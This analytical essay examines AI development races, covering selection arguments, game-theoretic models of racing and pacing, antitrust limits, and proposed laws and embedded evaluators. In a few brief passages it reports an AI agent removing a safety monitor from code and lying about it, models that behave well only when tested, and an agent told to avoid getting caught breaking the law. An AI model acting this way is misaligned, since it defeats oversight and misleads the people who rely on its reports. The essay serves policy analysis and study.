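In all these models, developers adjust to their rivals, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes an argument that works even if they don't. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft abandoned Internet Explorer and built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

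This could happen among ten developers of equal size if nine are careful and grow by 50% a year, while the tenth cuts corners and doubles in size every year. After eight years, the tenth would be larger than the other nine combined. The industry as a whole would be less careful even though no individual company had become so, and customers and investors would expect the pace set by the careless company. The other nine would have to copy its methods or accept a smaller share of the industry each year.

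Hendrycks applies the argument mainly to AI systems. One company might tell its AI agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies have a reason to copy it. He concludes that even if some developers build AIs that care about people, less altruistic AIs will outcompete those AIs.

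This view depends on whether carelessness makes a company or an AI system spread faster. Hendrycks accepts that useful traits also spread, as do traits that merely make a system look useful. If customers avoided AI that misbehaves, the careful companies would be the ones doubling every year, and selection would produce Anthropic's race to the top. But customers can only react to failures that have happened. A company with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe has a 92% chance of getting through eight years without one, and during those years it looks just as safe as its rivals and grows faster. Markets can be quite good at weeding out frequent small faults, but customers may not learn of a rare and enormous one until it has caused a catastrophe.

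The argument is weaker for the companies themselves. Selection works best on large populations over many generations, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier. With so few, luck or one founder's convictions can matter more than a difference in growth rates. AI systems fit the argument better because developers can copy and modify them in great numbers within months. Hendrycks concedes that global and economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent competition and so stop selection.

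### Where the models fit badly

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts worse behaviour than AI companies seem to show. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally capable, so *D* is close to zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the leader would then take almost no precautions unless enmity were also close to zero. Yet both companies do a good deal of safety testing, and Anthropic has just delayed the training of its next model. The gap between their unreleased models may be larger than it looks from outside, but some of the paper's assumptions are probably wrong as well.

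One of them is that each point of safety takes away a full point of speed. Suppose it takes away only *k* points. The follower then has to cut its safety by *D*/*k* to overtake, so the leader can maintain safety of *D*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, the same reduction as halving the enmity. This supports the race to the top, because a company that publishes a safety method that slows development less lowers *k* for everyone. If customers value the resulting reliability enough, *k* could be negative, and competition alone would then make developers careful.

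None of this does much to reduce the delay that restraint causes, though. Spending two months on safeguards before a release delays it by two months, unless the company can do the work while something else is holding up the release. The assumption that safety slows developers down is therefore close to right for restraint, though it overstates the delay from careful design and testing.

A second assumption is that one winner takes everything. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so coming second is currently quite profitable. That lowers the effective enmity and makes skimping on safety less attractive. Moving later can even be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy AI prematurely, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Learning this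 way requires another firm to go first and everyone to survive the result.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winning team can cause a disaster, but in reality several companies run powerful systems at the same time, and carelessness at any of them might cause one. A single winner could still emerge if AI systems take over the work of building their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few weeks might then grow until nobody could catch up. Developers who expect this have a reason to act now as though the winner will take everything.

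The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also have each firm choose only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out. Real developers choose again with every training run and release. They can become more careful as the danger gets clearer, and they can respond to what their rivals do, which is why some newer models find that rivals may restrain each other. But repeated choices do not necessarily help. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching their dangerous equilibrium this way, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' last cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the race in which fear of falling behind was one reason players chose unsafe development.

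### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Some critics think the pessimists are making the problem worse by describing it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners and raise the risk of conflict between countries, in addition to any harm from a real race. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

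Ó hÉigeartaigh put the point more strongly in a 2025 passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He writes that the story of the United States and China racing for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and to a significant extent remains one. He adds that China's own discussion of AI differs from the story in important respects, and that many of the people promoting the story stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the same story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, but it is not independent support because it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

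The models show how such talk could do damage. In a stag hunt, convincing a developer that its rival is racing is enough to make it race. Talk can also raise enmity. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Anyone who takes that literally has an enmity of at least 1, because they consider a rival's success at least as bad as the worst accident. If race talk raised the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 could maintain only half as much safety. The chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70% without any change in the technology.

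Someone who believes there is a race can reply that Ó hÉigeartaigh has conceded the main point, since he says in the same passage that a race to AGI does exist, mostly among companies based in the United States. On this reply, competition between a few companies in California is enough to produce every result of the models above. This seems right about the companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubted that even they were racing to AGI yet, but that doubt is much harder to maintain in late 2026.

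People who hold this view can also argue that the story of an AI race could start one even if the story is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is sympathetic to Ó hÉigeartaigh, notes that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Denying that there is a race would no longer stop it at that point.

Another reply is that governments have reasons to race regardless of what anyone tells them. A mathematical model from the research organisation RAND suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour speeding up. But the model starts from governments' perceptions of the benefits and risks, and the critics accuse technology companies of shaping those perceptions.

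The dispute about China affects whether anyone will restrain the companies racing to develop AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". If competition does wear caution away, a rule that slows nobody down would not require the precautions that delay development most, which companies are least likely to take on their own.

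## The view that rivals will hold back when the danger is shared

Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete to sell the least tested medicine. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to outside incentives that are stronger in established industries. Customers avoid a product with a bad record or pay less for it, courts make the manufacturer compensate people it injures, and regulators can fine the firm or keep the product off the market. Firms still compete, but while meeting a minimum level of safety that most people accept.

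All of these incentives can fail, and they look weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Developers may misjudge their own systems, which are hard to interpret, and regulators usually know less than developers do. Much of the harm would also fall on people other than the developer and its customers, such as a defendant whom a court's biased risk-assessment program rates as dangerous. Liability cannot make a company pay more than it is worth. Hardly any regulation was aimed at AI when Askell and colleagues wrote. There is more now, but they also worried that companies could move to escape national rules.

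Companies may still have a reason of their own to hold back, because a bad enough disaster would ruin them too. The third view relies on this self-interest, so it requires only that developers expect to be harmed by the disaster and think their rivals expect the same, even if none of them is conscientious.

### When care becomes the better choice

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a table like the ones for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. A careful developer gets *a* if its rival is also careful and *b* if the rival races. A racing developer gets *c* if its rival is careful and *d* if the rival races too. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is the better choice when

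*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this easier to satisfy:

- High trust: the developer thinks the rival will probably be careful (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: being the only careful one costs little (*b* is not too low).
- Low advantage: racing against a careful rival gains little (*c* is low).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both race (*d* is low).

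In the earlier stag hunt, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 4, 1, 3 and 2, being careful was the better choice only if a developer thought its rival more likely than not to be careful. If the payoff for being the only careful developer rises from 1 to 1.5, a probability above one third is enough. A company that visibly trusts its rival also gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust can spread in the same way.

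A shared danger affects several of these conditions at once. It makes racing less attractive, but it also unhelpfully lowers *b*, since a careful developer can die in a disaster that its rival caused. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the danger from one racing developer lowers each developer's expected payoff by *x*, and that the danger from two lowers it by 1.5*x*. The payoffs then change from 3, 1, 4 and 2 to 3, 1 − *x*, 4 − *x* and 2 − 1.5*x*.

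| *x* | Rival is careful: care / race | Rival races: care / race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 / 3.5 | 0.5 / 1.25 | Race either way |
| 1.5 | 3 / 2.5 | −0.5 / −0.25 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | −2 / −2.5 | Be careful either way |

A moderate shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to be careful if its rival is. The danger must be much larger to make a developer careful when its rival isn't, because the rival's carelessness already creates most of the danger, and the developer's restraint removes only what it would have added.

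### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they wrote in response to Amodei's call for pacing. Their firms care only about profit and can change course at any time. The model works as follows:

- Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is all the progress it has made so far.
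- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed therefore outruns it.
- There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

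The simplest case has a constant hazard λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms pace themselves to the threshold, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), and nothing goes wrong. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. Racing therefore gives them extra growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and joint pacing is at least as good for them when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

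With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, this is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster in each year of racing.

The formula compares only two joint outcomes, so it isn't by itself the condition for an equilibrium. Each firm chooses its own speed, and one that races while its rival paces gains from its own progress without the rival's extra progress offsetting that gain. If α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and the rival would keep pacing regardless, racing would benefit the firm whenever the hazard was below (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25. The prospect of retaliation can deter the firm. If its rival sees the move immediately and starts racing too, the firm gets no head start and ends up with the payoff from joint racing. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium from a hazard of 0.1 upwards, but this relies on each firm seeing what the other is doing.

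Racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.25. When the firms are level, one that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the leading firm. A firm with a lead can reduce the danger for a while by waiting at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, waiting is worth the lost profit only when the hazard is above 0.25.

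Below 0.1, racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 0.25, pacing is the only one. The middle range is like the stag hunt, since both firms would prefer to pace but may get stuck racing. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs by reducing the growth that firms give up when they pace. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1.

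The pacing equilibrium requires a firm that is ahead to let its rival catch up, so the firm gives up its whole lead. Anthropic and OpenAI may tolerate this if they are about level, but it would be a lot to ask of a company with a long private lead. The equilibrium also requires the firms to start near the threshold. If they are already well above it, their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and they may prefer to keep racing. With the numbers above, a hazard of 0.15 and profits discounted at 0.3 a year, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year, but Amodei has talked of needing an extra year or two.

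Because firms' choices depend on the hazard, a safety improvement can also make disaster more likely. Suppose an improvement lowers the hazard above the threshold from 0.12 to 0.08 and changes nothing else. Racing is now less dangerous, so firms that might have paced at no risk will race instead. If they do so for ten years, the chance of a disaster is about 55%.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

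*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also allows for unreleased models by adding a lag between a firm's internal progress and its deployment. The rival learns of the progress only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profit and danger. A firm can therefore speed up in secret for the length of the lag. The rival will race once it finds out, but by then it can no longer close the firm's lead, and the firm earns more than the rival until disaster strikes.

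The table shows the longest lag that pacing can survive, calculated from the same numbers as before. Payoffs are in units of a firm's current yearly profit.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 5 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | 55 months |
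| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. At a hazard of 0.11, a private lead of five months would break the arrangement, whereas at 0.20 the firms could tolerate years of secrecy. These durations depend on the assumed growth and discount rates, but the general pattern does not. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the period of secrecy.

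This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information about capabilities usually made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model could not respond to one another, so learning that a rival was just ahead could only tempt a team to gamble. Here, the same information also lets a firm punish a rival that breaks away, and expecting punishment discourages the rival from trying. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help where companies might be able to restrain each other. If they are going to race regardless, the older result may be closer to the truth.

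### Waiting for the other firm to stop

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why agreement should be so hard if both men meant it.

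Stopping is irreversible in this model, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. Two firms that stop can therefore keep selling what they have without further risk. If each sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology further than a monopolist might have taken it, but only up to a limit. At that limit, a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

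The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls further behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, although equilibria in which they stop may also remain. In the paper's numerical example, news of a stop would have to take more than 15 units of time on average, while a race would typically end in disaster after one.

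Better monitoring removes that equilibrium, but each firm would still like to stop second, because whoever stops last keeps a slightly better product for good. Each therefore has a reason to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. If each firm quickly learns what the other has done, the advantage from waiting is small and neither waits for long, so the technology goes only a little past the limit.

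Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other is irrational and will never stop. When the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop together at a common date, but they may also race to the end. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

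More transparency can make matters worse. In one example, each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at only about 8%. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even this little trust can support a joint stop if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When news arrives somewhat faster, each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. Between these two thresholds, news arrives soon enough to make waiting attractive but too late to make stopping first safe.

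*Cooperating against Catastrophe* probably describes a pause in training better than the July model does, because a pause can be reversed. The July model fits decisions that are hard to undo, such as giving up chips or disbanding a research team. It suggests that announcing a date for everyone to stop may be less stable than it looks, particularly if companies can check on each other only after a delay.

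### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A lab may hurry because it wants profits sooner, because others bear some of the danger, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan separates these motives in his three-lab model. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. A racing lab would demand a reduction of about 8.3%, which breaks down as follows.

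| Source of pressure | Reduction demanded for a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting, because later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Harm to others, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| The contest, because delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize | 7.5% |

A rule that slowed all three labs together would need only the first 0.25%, since no lab would fall behind the others. However, Gan did not measure the 7.5%. He set the strength of the contest to match the racing he had assumed.

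If the labs were not competing, they would slow down voluntarily and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each lab would still consider only part of the hazard. If the labs still competed but each considered all the hazard from its own research, the chance would be 33%. A common rule would lower it to about 6% if safety research received 5% of computing power, and to the 4.1% given earlier if it received 25%.

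The contest accounts for part of the difference between racing and the common rule in every version. Its share depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the harm to others, because the two forces multiply each other. The share is 91% if he removes the contest first and 39% if he removes it second. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, these shares would be 69% and 20%.

A shared danger does restrain these labs, but competition affects them more. One lab slowing down alone doesn't change this much. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Voluntary pledges to go slowly fail in this model because each lab sets its research share once and cannot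 punish a rival that cheats. This pessimistic assumption is the main reason Gan finds no voluntary pacing, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* sometimes does.

Complete openness would slow these labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read the results.

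### The same argument applied to states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and, above all, how bad each state thinks losing control would be. Both states may pause ("Safe Harmony"), both may race ("Preemption"), or either outcome may be stable ("Trust"). Under "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

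A simplified case shows how bad a catastrophe must seem for both states to keep pausing. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause wins unless a catastrophe happens, which has a 15% chance, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of winning. The pause is stable if *C* is at least about 2.3. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will put *C* far above that, but a government that sees the worst case as an expensive accident will not.

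*Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. A smaller prize would make a pause easier to sustain. This paper and the one presenting the two-state model are not entirely independent, since Leonard Dung worked on both. Two of his co-authors on the two-state model also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their evidence that governments are moving towards a pause is largely open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone had shown it to be safe. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but the model depends on what the decision-makers believe.

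### Whether real companies meet the conditions

Companies' behaviour likewise depends on the hazard they perceive. Amodei's reported estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, if spread evenly over ten years, is a hazard of about 0.01 to 0.03 a year, far below the 0.1 at which pacing became possible in the worked example. Spread over two years, it is about 0.05 to 0.14 a year, a range that includes the cutoff. The comparison is rough, since his estimate covers more than the case in which everyone races, and the cutoff depends on the value of faster development. But it suggests that racing could be worthwhile even for one of the more worried executives. A less worried rival would have more reason to race, and Zuckerberg's opposition to an industry-wide slowdown suggests that not all executives see the danger the same way.

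The disaster would also have to ruin the companies themselves. An AI takeover presumably would. A biological attack planned with one company's model could kill a great many people while leaving its competitors in business, and they might even gain its customers. A smaller accident could become a shared danger if governments responded by restricting the whole industry, as they did with nuclear power, but a company would hold back for this reason only if it expected the restrictions beforehand. It would also have to value its own future, and a company that expects to fail unless it catches up has less to lose from a disaster than one that is comfortably profitable.

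Each company then has to see what several rivals are doing. The reasoning about a joint stop in *Racing to Ruin* extends to several firms if they all see each other immediately. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI could watch each other closely and still learn too late that Meta or a Chinese developer had kept going. A follower that races until it is level does no harm in the September model, because it then starts pacing like the leader, but one that never intends to pace would use the time the leader spends pacing to overtake it.

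Neither of the papers by Fudenberg and Koh includes the harm a disaster would do to the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms would be more willing to pace if they took some account of social losses, and executives who would die in the same catastrophe as everybody else have an obvious reason to take account of them. But companies that consider only profit can agree with each other and still choose a race that the public would reject. In the example, at a hazard of 0.05, both firms are better off racing (6.7 against 5), and ten years of racing would carry a 39% chance of disaster. More trust or better monitoring between the firms would not change this, because both prefer to race.

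## The view that care must be required by law, and how it could be checked

If every company prefers to race, trust between them will not protect the public, but a law could still require them all to take care. Even conscientious developers have a reason to ask for such a law, because a developer that delays a release to repair its safeguards loses much less if its rivals have to do the same.

The leading companies now make this argument themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It also says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei published his second essay on pacing the same day. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de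 frontera*, he thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

A rule changes behaviour only if breaking it is unprofitable. Suppose a company could earn an extra $5 billion by secretly skipping a required delay, and the regulator would catch it one time in four. The fine would have to be more than $20 billion to deter a company that cared only about money. If inspectors caught it four times in five, a fine just over $6.25 billion would be enough. A regulator that finds out in time and can block the release needs no such fine, because the company loses the profit it broke the rule to get. In a stag hunt, where developers mainly need assurance that the others will also be careful, even a small penalty could be enough.

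### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

A private agreement would be quicker than a law, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and courts generally treat a pact between rivals to limit output as harshly as price-fixing. A promise between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI not to train more capable models for a year could closely resemble such a pact. European law has a similar prohibition. It exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but an agreement to slow technical progress would not easily qualify.

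Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful in its own case. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making nearly the same argument.

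Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow a technology down. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled the case without admitting it. If the accusation was right, they had agreed to delay a technology at the public's expense. A cartel of AI companies could do the same and describe its wish for less competition as concern for safety.

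Competition law still lets each company slow down alone, publish its safety methods, or join the others in lobbying for a law. Working together on technical standards for testing is also less risky than agreeing on a speed of development. But a public offer to pause if rivals do the same carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated public invitations to collude as unlawful in other industries. It is uncertain how a court would treat a genuine safety pause, and that may be enough for a company's lawyers to advise against one.

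A statute would largely remove the problem, since the companies would be obeying a limit rather than agreeing on one. Congress could also give the job to an industry body under public supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Hassabis proposed a similar body in the summer, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers.

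### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei outlines a law for frontier companies with five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
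- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, not only those that volunteer.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. An agency could make the wait substantially longer.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set thresholds of capability, and block any model that passed one without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

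The pacing rule goes further than the power to block dangerous models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in detail, notes that the agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent risk. Amodei suggests giving this job to CAISSI, an AI safety body within the US government's standards institute. He does not say where the thresholds should be.

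Amodei's proposed federal law would set a minimum, so states could mostly set stricter rules. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a company could comply with every rule and still owe compensation for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei doesn't think liability would be enough on its own. Mowshowitz rejects much of the essay but agrees with him on both points.

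The waiting period is the most novel of the five. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Research would continue during the wait, but with the older model. Suppose the new model would let a company do research 1.5 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company would do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, a delay of 30 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the delay would be 60 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a larger effect as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

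One of OpenAI's two proposed principles for common standards is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This resembles Amodei's pacing rule. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

OpenAI's other principle is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if researchers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Amodei's thresholds would let capability rise as long as safety kept up, while OpenAI's limits would also depend on how capable people had become. Altman calls this "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence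 Control Question* (2026), and says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

OpenAI does not say in its post who would set these limits or whether they would have the force of law. If the developers set the limits themselves, they would again face problems under competition law, and nothing would stop a company from later abandoning the limits.

### Why others want a halt or a much longer slowdown

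The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied many of Gan's inputs, supports Amodei's rules on assessment, testing and evaluators and likes the waiting period. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains why the group thinks an American law would fall well short. He and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so China would overtake it if it slowed down alone for that long, and an international agreement is probably necessary.

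They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

Amodei could reply that safety work needs much less time than this. But by his own figures, slowing development only in the United States still seems to allow too little time, because the extra year or two that he thinks would help so much could use up the whole American lead over China.

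Lifland's modelling suggests that the waiting period would fit within the lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months at the median, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay would use up roughly 30% to 80% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, if Chinese developers kept the same pace. Lifland calls these numbers highly uncertain. The delays could also be shorter, because he assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

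To address Chinese competition, Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, which could lengthen the lead. His September plan also called for coordination with China on safety. These aims conflict somewhat. After that essay, according to Hot Air, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

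A pause before negotiations might reassure China, but it could also lead China to race. In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind sometimes races because the leader has paused. The plan works best if the Chinese government fears losing control of AI about as much as the American one does.

Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, without waiting for a treaty or a law. He therefore sides with a position known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He calculates that if six more generations of Anthropic's models were enough to put AI beyond anyone's control, the company's experimental 14-day wait would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for a legal wait of 90 days gives 540 days, or about 18 months. This assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which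 Häggström calls optimistic, and the smaller delays in Lifland's model support his view.

Häggström rejects the idea that a careful developer needs a rule before it can act. In the toy examples, though, most of the danger remained when a single company stopped, so the case for SURA depends a great deal on its second half, which is that a leading company that gave up a fortune because it feared its own product might persuade the public to demand a law. Some politicians already want one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

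A halt would be easier to check than pacing in one respect. Inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was running a large training job, and wouldn't have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough. But researchers could keep finding more efficient methods on a small scale, so training a dangerous model might take less computing power at the end of a long halt than at the beginning.

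### What outsiders can see, and what takes an insider

Outsiders can test a released model and estimate a data centre's computing power from its size and electricity supply. But they can't tell how capable a company's unreleased models are, how much of its computing power goes to safety, or whether its researchers are using a new model to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period would be almost impossible to enforce from outside, because it restricts what a company does with a model that nobody else may know exists.

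Incident reports cover some of this, but they depend on the company noticing the problem and admitting it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this. A legal duty to report makes silence riskier, especially if the law also protects employees who speak up.

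An audit goes further, because the auditor can ask for records and run its own tests. But it covers only one period, and the company usually knows when the auditor is coming. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being evaluated, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

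Embedded evaluators would be at the company all the time, an idea Amodei takes from banking supervision. At the largest American banks, government examiners work more or less continuously, read confidential internal records, and can require the bank to correct the problems they find. An evaluator with similar access to an AI company could read the training logs, see which models its researchers were using, and compare what the company told the government with what its engineers told each other. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but without a law the evaluators have no power to stop anything.

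Banking also shows the limits of good access. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. An AI evaluator would have a harder job, since banking supervisors at least know how to measure a bank's capital. Lifland doubts that the government could avoid contested judgements about AI models, given the current state of risk assessment. He would still give it the power to block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

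The evaluators also have to be independent. Hot Air argues that most qualified evaluators belong to a movement with close ties to Anthropic. The article relies heavily on insinuation, but its concern is reasonable in a small field where evaluators may have worked for the companies they inspect or hope to do so later. Amodei would allow either government employees or licensed private organisations to do the evaluations. Public funding and a ban on moving straight into a job at an inspected company would help keep either group independent.

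### Limiting computing power instead of judging safety

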